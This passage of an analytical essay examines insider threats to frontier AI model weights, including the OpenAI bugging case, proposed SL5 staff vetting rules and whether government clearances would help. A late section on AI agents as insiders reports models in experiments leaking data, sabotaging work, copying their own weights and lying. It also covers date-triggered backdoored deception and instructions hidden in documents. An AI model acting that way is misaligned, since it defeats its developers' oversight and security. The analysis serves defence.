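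The sentence is short compared with those given to people who took classified information. Teixeira, who had no foreign handler, received 15 years for sharing intelligence with friends. An employee who steals a company's secrets may expect a much lighter punishment, especially if prosecutors cannot show which government he meant to help.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 someone found a recorder hidden in OpenAI's executive conference room, plugged into a USB port on the back of the television. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi software engineer at the company, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

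AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) describes the evidence in the criminal complaint against the employee, Alfozan. The conference room had no security camera when the recording device was placed there. Cameras elsewhere had recorded Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. He had also used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the complaint says it filmed him checking behind the television. Days before the arrest, staff opened an unattended bag and found his wallet and a similar recorder.

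OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to study the device and work out where it came from. As with the records of Teixeira's searches, OpenAI's other records were most useful once there was something to investigate, because an employee who walks past a conference room or looks up its calendar is not obviously doing anything wrong.

Prosecutors say Alfozan installed the device on 28 September, about two days before it was found, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. However, The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that investigators found dozens of recordings on his computer of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September. If the investigators are right, he had been recording for weeks by some other means. Prosecutors also say he appears to have uploaded some recordings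 to Dropbox. If he did, finding the device quickly did not keep those conversations inside the company.

It is still unclear what Alfozan wanted the recordings for. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family had encouraged him to join an AI initiative in the kingdom, and that he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyers deny that he has any special or covert ties to the Saudi government. They say he was about to start parental leave and his wife had to leave because her work authorisation was ending, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*.

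In mid-November prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, a foreign agent or a thief of trade secrets. Within days they wrote that many of the recordings involved discussions of possible trade secrets. They then told the court they had found trade-secret material on his computer. Those statements may be consistent if prosecutors have found sensitive material but can't yet prove theft.

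On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes him as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

OpenAI said in October that it had no indications that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The company has an interest in saying so, and it made the statement only four days after the arrest. But the later allegations concern recordings and photographs, not weights.

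### How the companies found out

In one official count, sources in foreign intelligence services exposed about half of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage. No public evidence suggests that such a source played any part in the Google or OpenAI case. Google learned the full extent of Ding's uploads only after a tip about a public speech he had given, and the OpenAI investigation began with an object in a conference room.

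Ding needed investors, so he had to advertise what he knew. He claimed on a slide in Beijing that fewer than ten people in the world had built or could build computing systems of that size. If he had given the same files to a foreign intelligence service and stayed at Google, there would have been no speech to report. Google would still have known about 66 files, but it had already closed its inquiry into them.

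Even so, the inquiry is a more encouraging example of monitoring than most of the government cases, because Google's own staff noticed suspicious uploads before any outsider reported Ding. Its weaknesses were that it came more than 18 months after his first upload and that Google accepted his word.

Both companies acted quickly once they had strong evidence. Agents searched Ding's home eight days after the tip, and arrested Alfozan nine days after the recorder was found. By contrast, investigators needed more than a year to build their case against Ana Montes.

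The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes the indictment of three engineers accused of taking secrets from Google and other companies and moving confidential data to places including Iran. The announcement does not allege that they took a model's weights.

### Has an employee stolen a frontier model?

There appears to be no publicly known case of a developer's own employee stealing a frontier model's weights. An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked its Miqu model, and Meta had already shared Llama widely before someone posted it online.

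This absence is some evidence that clumsy attempts are not common. Among known American offenders who began spying in 1990 or later, about half passed nothing or spied for less than a year. If dozens of AI employees had tried to take weights, a few would probably have made an obvious mistake, as Ding did with his speech.

It is much weaker evidence that nobody has succeeded. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each theft had a one in five chance of becoming public by now. If there had been one theft, the chance of hearing nothing about it would be 80 percent. If there had been ten independent thefts, the chance of hearing about none of them would be:

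0.8^10 ≈ 11 percent

On that assumption, the silence makes ten thefts rather unlikely but says little about one or two.

The true chance of a careful theft becoming public may be lower than one in five. Copying a model leaves the original in place, the buyer can run the copy in private, and a company that discovers the theft may prefer not to announce it. There has also not been much time for a well-hidden theft to come to light. The best-known quiet spies spied for at least six years before they were arrested, and GPT-4, one of the first models to cost tens of millions of dollars to train, came out only in 2023.

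### The draft rules for staff

In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of the clearance system. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. They thank the chief information security officer of OpenAI and the deputy chief information security officer of Anthropic, among other contributors, but note that the contributors do not necessarily endorse all of the draft. The rules are therefore a proposal and don't describe what either company does today.

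Every job would have one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access it gives to protected models and to the systems that secure them. The levels range from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for the custodians of the weights.

| Level | Vetting | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Questionnaire and background checks | A nondisclosure agreement and monitoring |
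| SenL-3 | Questionnaire and background checks | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and with references | Also notifying the company of travel, and two-person approval of sensitive actions |
| SenL-5 | The same kinds of interviews as SenL-4 | Also special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving the company |

The questionnaire, called a "Private SF-86", is modelled on the government form that clearance applicants fill in. A company would check the answers against sources that private employers may lawfully use. The interviews at the top two levels could correct a weakness in Snowden's reinvestigation, in which investigators got character references only from his mother and his girlfriend.

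The company would rescreen people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. A move to a more sensitive job or a warning from monitoring would also trigger a new screening. If a SenL-5 employee's personal crisis begins at a random point in the cycle and nothing else draws attention to it, the next scheduled screening is on average six and a half months away. That wait is much shorter than under the government's old system of reinvestigations every few years, but an insider could copy an unguarded model long before then.

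Monitoring would also increase with the level, from periodic criminal checks and account audits to intensive tracking of how custodians use the most restricted systems. A team from information security, personnel security, physical security, legal and human resources would handle warnings and could suspend a person's access. Such a team might have connected Google's upload records with Ding's badge scans and long absences.

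Only SenL-5 employees would be allowed to enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be there at all times. Anyone else, including a repair technician or a SenL-4 colleague, would need a SenL-5 escort for the whole visit, and the company would log everything the visitor did.

Sensitive operations on the weights would need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a cryptographic key between people so that neither can act alone. They consider the second person particularly important because private vetting is weak against sophisticated adversaries.

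The draft also treats AI models as possible insiders, since a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the network. This version has no measures specifically for that threat, although many of the defences against foreign states would help.

### Would the draft have stopped Ding or Alfozan?

The rules on second jobs and travel fit Ding's case closely. At SenL-4, Ding would have had to tell Google about his five-month stay in China, and even at SenL-3 he would have faced restrictions on working for a start-up there. But he lied when Google asked him about other employment, so he might have lied on a form too. His answers would have helped only if somebody had checked them against other records.

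It is also unclear how high his level would have been. The levels depend mainly on access to models and critical infrastructure, and he was a mid-level engineer who worked on chips and data-centre software. A company focused mostly on weights could classify such a job quite low.

Alfozan's case shows how hard it is to interpret foreign ties. He was a US permanent resident who had travelled to and from Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years, according to his lawyers. An interviewer would probably have asked about those trips, but plenty of immigrants visit home often and keep in touch with influential people there. Thiergart says a very high proportion of technical staff at AI laboratories are not US citizens. A company that rejected people for ordinary foreign connections would lose many loyal researchers, as the wartime bomb projects would have if they had rejected every scientist with communist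 sympathies.

### Why private vetting may need government help

Thiergart and colleagues call their framework the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they acknowledge that private vetting is "inherently limited". One of the open questions they list is whether such vetting can be good enough for SL5.

A company can ask an applicant about foreign contacts and call his references, but it generally cannot see what intelligence agencies know about those contacts. For example, interviews with Klaus Fuchs's colleagues would not have revealed that his name was in the notebook of a suspect in an earlier spy case. Private employers also usually cannot give routine polygraph tests.

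In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues suggest three kinds of government involvement. A laboratory could take on classified contracts, which might allow its staff to go through official vetting. The government could agree to share information about risks. Or Congress could create new legal powers to vet people who work on the most capable models. They do not choose among these, but ask organisations with experience of private or official vetting for evidence on which would be sufficient.

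## Would government clearances stop an insider from taking model weights?

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would leave companies in charge of their own security, perhaps with some official help. Others would put the most advanced AI work under government control, with cleared staff and guarded sites. Critics reply that insiders have leaked secrets from classified programmes since Los Alamos. Clearances may still be useful, but these leaks show that they are not enough. The controls that look most effective for protecting model weights don't depend on clearances.

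### The argument for government control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in 2024. His essay on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, from the series *Situational Awareness*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A finished model is a file, so anyone who copies it gets the result of all the money and research behind it.
2. Once AI systems can do AI research, foreign intelligence services will make stealing them a top priority and spend billions of dollars on it.
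3. A private company can't withstand that. An unnamed security expert estimated that China could probably take the weights even after an all-out private security effort, and that only something like a government project would cut the chance to below 10 percent.
4. Only a government can vet staff intensely, threaten them with prison for leaking, and draw on the expertise of agencies such as the NSA.

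Aschenbrenner concludes that researchers should hold clearances, work in secure government-style facilities, accept constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave. In *IV. The Project*, a later essay in the series, he writes that security alone is almost enough reason for a government project, which he expects by 2027 or 2028. The project would not have to nationalise the laboratories, which could work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

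*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and claims that China's Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory. It also notes that a commission advising Congress on China has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI. Arnold has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy, but in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) he still wants laboratories treated as strategic national assets. He worries about timing, because secure data centres take years to build while models improve within months.

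The claim about penetration goes well beyond the public evidence, which includes no case of an employee stealing a frontier model from its developer. The expert's estimate also covers every way of stealing weights, including hacking from abroad. Clearances don't stop foreign hackers, so the estimate supports government help with network defence at least as much as it supports giving engineers clearances.

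Aschenbrenner himself points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets without clearances. People at these firms told him they could wipe out their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor. He thinks AI companies could protect their secrets as well against ordinary economic espionage, but not against a state that made the theft its top priority.

He also argues that a company whose security measures slow its research by 10 percent might fall behind its rivals, but that the country would be better off if every company accepted the delay. This is a good argument for rules that apply to every company, but those rules could require bandwidth caps and two-person controls without giving anyone a clearance.

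### What the leaks prove

The Manhattan Project separated its working groups, put scientists and their families in government-run housing, and closely monitored their outside communications, as AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* recounts. At least four Soviet spies still worked at Los Alamos. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira also held clearances when they leaked classified material. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record is imperfect.

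Critics can't show that clearances add nothing, because they would need evidence that cleared people steal as often as they would without vetting, monitoring or the threat of prison. Nobody has that evidence, since we don't know what rejected applicants would have done if they had been cleared.

Vetting could fail often and still help. If, to use invented figures, 50 people can copy a model's weights and each has a one in 1,000 chance of stealing them, the chance of at least one theft is about 5 percent. Vetting that halved each person's chance would reduce the total to about 2.5 percent. Cutting the number of people from 50 to ten would reduce it to about 1 percent, and doing both would reduce it to about 0.5 percent. A short access list can therefore reduce the risk of theft more than quite good vetting.

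Aschenbrenner's main historical example of successful secrecy did not depend on clearances either. It only required a few people to keep quiet. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish the finding, and he reluctantly agreed. In 1941 a German physicist wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and the German project turned to heavy water. According to Aschenbrenner, Fermi's figures would have let the Germans correct the mistake.

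Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it unclear whether a single government project would improve security. The project would have more resources and fewer systems to protect (though not necessarily fewer components), but it might also provoke larger and earlier attacks. The forum version of the paper concludes that weights would probably become harder to steal, but that China might also try harder to steal them.

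### What the government has that a company lacks

Government investigators can compare an applicant's answers with intelligence files, which a company can't see. This advantage helps only if officials look in the files and act on what they find, which they did not do with Klaus Fuchs.

Agencies may also know whom a foreign service is trying to recruit. A warning during recruitment would do much more to protect weights than news of a completed theft, but agencies may not have one. Their sources abroad have often exposed spies only years after the spying began. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

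Companies can hire some of this expertise. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. A former intelligence officer knows how foreign services approach their targets, but no longer has access to the agency's current files.

Unlike most private employers, the government can also give routine polygraph tests, but these probably add little beyond some deterrence and a few admissions.

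Official accreditation of secure rooms may be more valuable than polygraphs. The draft standard adapts the government's rules for rooms that hold compartmented intelligence, including a requirement that guards respond to alarms within five minutes if secret material is out in the open. But it lets the company's own chief security officer accredit the rooms. An outside inspector would find it easier than that officer would to reject a room that an important project needs urgently.

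Finally, secrecy law lets prosecutors threaten harsher punishment, as the gap between Teixeira's sentence and Linwei Ding's suggests. But trade secret cases can also end in long sentences, as Peter Williams's did.

### What clearances leave unchanged

Vetting can still miss people who leak for reasons of conscience. Government control could create more of them, since an engineer who joined a company to build consumer products might object to military work. Other employees change after vetting, as the CIA officer Harold James Nicholson did after his divorce.

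A government project would still need administrators, and their clearances would not limit what their accounts could access. The CIA's hackers shared administrator passwords on the network from which Joshua Schulte took their tools.

Clearances also wouldn't remove the pressure to share. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users. The data centres that serve these users need copies of the weights, even though the users themselves don't. Aschenbrenner expects the data centres that run models to become much larger than those that train them, and worries that the larger ones will have weaker protection.

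### Five insiders and five controls

Five of the insiders described earlier had very different jobs and motives. Suppose each had held a similar job at an AI developer and wanted to copy a complete one-terabyte model. The table gives a judgment on whether each control would have stopped them, with the confidence level in brackets.

This analysis assumes that only people on a short list can open the weight file, while others use the model through an interface. A hardware cap limits outbound data so that copying the weights out would take a year. Staff check the bandwidth records, and searches keep people from carrying drives out. Under two-person integrity, entering the server room or running any operation that copies weights requires two people from different teams.

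| Insider | Vetting | Polygraph | Need-to-know | Egress limit | Two-person integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs, ideological scientist | Perhaps (low) | Perhaps (low) | Probably (medium) | Probably (medium) | Probably (medium) |
| Manning, junior analyst | Probably not (medium) | Probably not (high) | Probably (high) | Probably (high) | Probably (high) |
| Snowden, contractor administrator | Perhaps (low) | No (high) | Probably not (medium) | Probably (medium) | Probably (medium) |
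| Teixeira, young support technician | Perhaps (low) | Probably not (medium) | Perhaps (low) | Probably (high) | Probably (medium) |
| Williams, manager selling for money | Probably not (medium) | Perhaps (low) | Probably not (medium) | Perhaps (medium) | Probably (medium) |

Vetting could have excluded Fuchs, since British officials had heard of his communist past, but they wanted his skills and cleared him anyway. He was already spying when he reached Los Alamos, so there was something for a polygraph there to detect. A theoretical scientist can usually work with a model through an interface, so he would not have needed access to the weights file. A transfer cap that made copying the weights take a year would only have delayed him, since he spied for about eight years, unless somebody noticed the traffic. A two-person rule would have been less certain to stop him than to stop most insiders,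 because the Soviet Union had other spies at the same laboratory and could have tried to use two of them together. These three controls on the weights would not have kept him from passing on what he knew.

Manning would be the easiest to stop. A junior analyst would have no reason to be on the access list for model weights. She carried files out on rewritable discs, and if each held 700 megabytes, she would have needed more than 1,400 of them to carry one terabyte. Her initial vetting, even with a polygraph, would probably have found nothing, because her troubles came later. A review of her access after she overturned a table in December 2009 might well have stopped her.

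Snowden passed a polygraph a few months before his mass downloads began. A better reinvestigation would have found the CIA's complaints about him, but the NSA might have kept him anyway. An access list offers little protection against the machine's administrator unless someone else holds the encryption keys. If bandwidth were capped so that copying a model took a year, someone who went unnoticed for as long as Snowden did could still copy most of it, so the cap depends heavily on bandwidth records to reveal the copying. A two-person rule would have to require the second person to be present, because Snowden's colleagues had been willing to share their credentials.

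Officials could have refused Teixeira a clearance over his remarks about violence, though these were weak evidence that he would leak. He was cleared in 2021 and apparently began leaking in 2022, so an initial polygraph would probably have missed him. Need-to-know rules might have stopped him if the computers had enforced them, since a technician who repairs office workstations does not need access to model weights. Taking the weights out on paper, as he did with documents, would have been hopeless, because one terabyte would fill about 64 million pages at the rate the CIA's task force used for the data Schulte stole. Requiring a second person to be present would have seriously hindered him, since he did much of his copying on a thinly staffed night shift.

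Williams had already worked for an intelligence agency and held a senior job, so vetting would probably have approved him. Regular polygraphs might have caught him during his three years of selling, but he would have had a fair chance of passing them all. As general manager, he could have claimed he needed access to almost anything. He stole long enough to outlast the one-year cap, and if he controlled the bandwidth records, nobody else might have seen the evidence. A second person who did not work for him would have been the most direct obstacle.

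The comparison is biased against vetting, because all five insiders had already passed whatever checks they faced and the table omits people whom vetting turned away. It may also overstate the effectiveness of the egress limit and two-person integrity. These insiders stole documents and small programs by the methods available to them. Someone who knew about a bandwidth cap would plan around it, perhaps by recruiting a colleague in the data centre. The ratings are therefore better evidence of which controls suit large files than of how often each would succeed.

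### Controls a private laboratory can adopt

Limits on outbound data, enforced access lists, two-person approval, exit searches and independent logs all work without clearances. A hardware cap on outbound data, for example, slows cleared and uncleared employees equally. A company can set up these controls on its own property and write the duties they require into its contracts, though government accreditation might improve them.

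OpenAI adopted some controls of this kind in 2025. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, relays a Financial Times report that the company restricted sensitive projects to smaller groups, a practice it called "information tenting". It also installed fingerprint scanners and blocked internet connections unless someone approved them.

But a company can be able to restrict access without wanting to restrict it fully. Five people familiar with OpenAI told reporters that staff had warned for years about broad internal access (The Indian Express, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*). Anyone who could open the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. In August 2026, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. OpenAI says that it invests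 heavily in security and that its recent actions show its programme is working.

Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that leaders in such a tight race "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If DePue is right, Aschenbrenner's point about competition matters more than the one about clearances. A law or government contract that required the same controls of every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of adopting them.

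Official vetting would then be most useful for the few people on whom these controls still depend, such as the custodians of the weights and the staff who install the bandwidth cap. Two of them acting together could defeat a two-person rule. Vetting a few dozen custodians would also be much less disruptive than clearing thousands of researchers, many of whom are not American citizens and so could not normally get a clearance.

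### AI agents with staff-like access

Some insiders are now AI agents, systems that carry out tasks largely by themselves. Organisations increasingly give them accounts and permissions like those of employees. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They note that the definition also covers AI if "entity" replaces "person".

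Pistillo and colleagues point out that most American insider-risk rules still refer to a person or to personnel, although AI models already run on the Pentagon's classified networks. In experiments, models have tried to leak information, sabotage work, copy their own weights elsewhere and lie about what they had done. Pistillo and colleagues accept that behaviour in contrived tests does not show what a model will do at work. But there has been at least one serious incident outside the laboratory. According to Mint's *AI national security threat*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a technology company.

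Models and people have to be assessed differently, even if the risks they pose are "functionally indistinguishable", as Pistillo and colleagues call them. A clearance investigation looks at a person's debts, relatives, travel and past conduct, and a model has no such history to investigate. But a developer can put a model in the same tempting situation thousands of times and record everything it does, which would be impossible with an employee.

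Such tests share a weakness with vetting, because a model may behave well during testing and differently afterwards. Martin and Mercer describe experiments in which researchers trained models to change their behaviour on a certain date, and further training did not fully remove the deception. They also warn against reading human motives into such results, and admit that many established practices for vetting people have little evidence behind them.

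Outsiders can also influence an agent by hiding instructions in documents or code that it will read. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until software has screened it, with people reviewing anything suspicious. They acknowledge that the best available screening can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker.

When an AI agent gives one of the two approvals required for two-person integrity, a person, or at least a different model, should give the other. Two copies of the same model are less independent than two employees usually are, and an instruction that misleads one will probably mislead the other. An egress limit doesn't need to be adjusted for agents, because they can work all night and much faster than an engineer but can't send data any faster than the cap allows.

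Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and keep controls that would work even if the model evaded the tests and monitoring. A House bill, the AI INSIGHT Act, would apply some of these measures to federal civilian systems. Its sponsor said agencies would be able to limit each AI agent to the access its job requires, watch what it does and shut it off, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

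### American policy up to December 2026

The US government has begun to offer AI companies help with vetting, but none of the main steps described here would require the companies' staff to hold clearances. In a memorandum in early June 2026, the president told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies. The memorandum listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help, according to Homeland Security Newswire's reprint of *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

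A week later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American laboratories from frontier models, but industry opposition kept the idea out of an executive order that month.

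*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that risk-based vetting would let laboratories keep recruiting the best researchers from abroad. Humans First, a campaign group that wants tighter scrutiny, has warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information. The Anthropic episode suggests how disruptive a rule based on nationality alone would be, and such a rule would not have stopped Manning, Snowden or Teixeira, who were all Americans.

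On 29 September two senators introduced S. 5601, which would make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report how they vet staff, limit access, deal with insider threats and protect weights. It would cover companies that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* reports that suppliers would have to recertify the information at least every 90 days and notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of anything that posed an acute national security risk.

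The Senate bill's guidance on insider threats would be voluntary, as Vincent (2026) notes in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Under reporting rules, the Pentagon would learn what each company claims to do, but someone would still have to check those claims, as auditors checked the NSA's reforms after the Snowden leaks.

In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Its chair, Jay Clayton, called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" that AI companies and the government must guard against (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*). In November two House members introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require the NSA to review powerful models for dangerous capabilities, such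 as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, before release (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November elections, and it is still unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that the current Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
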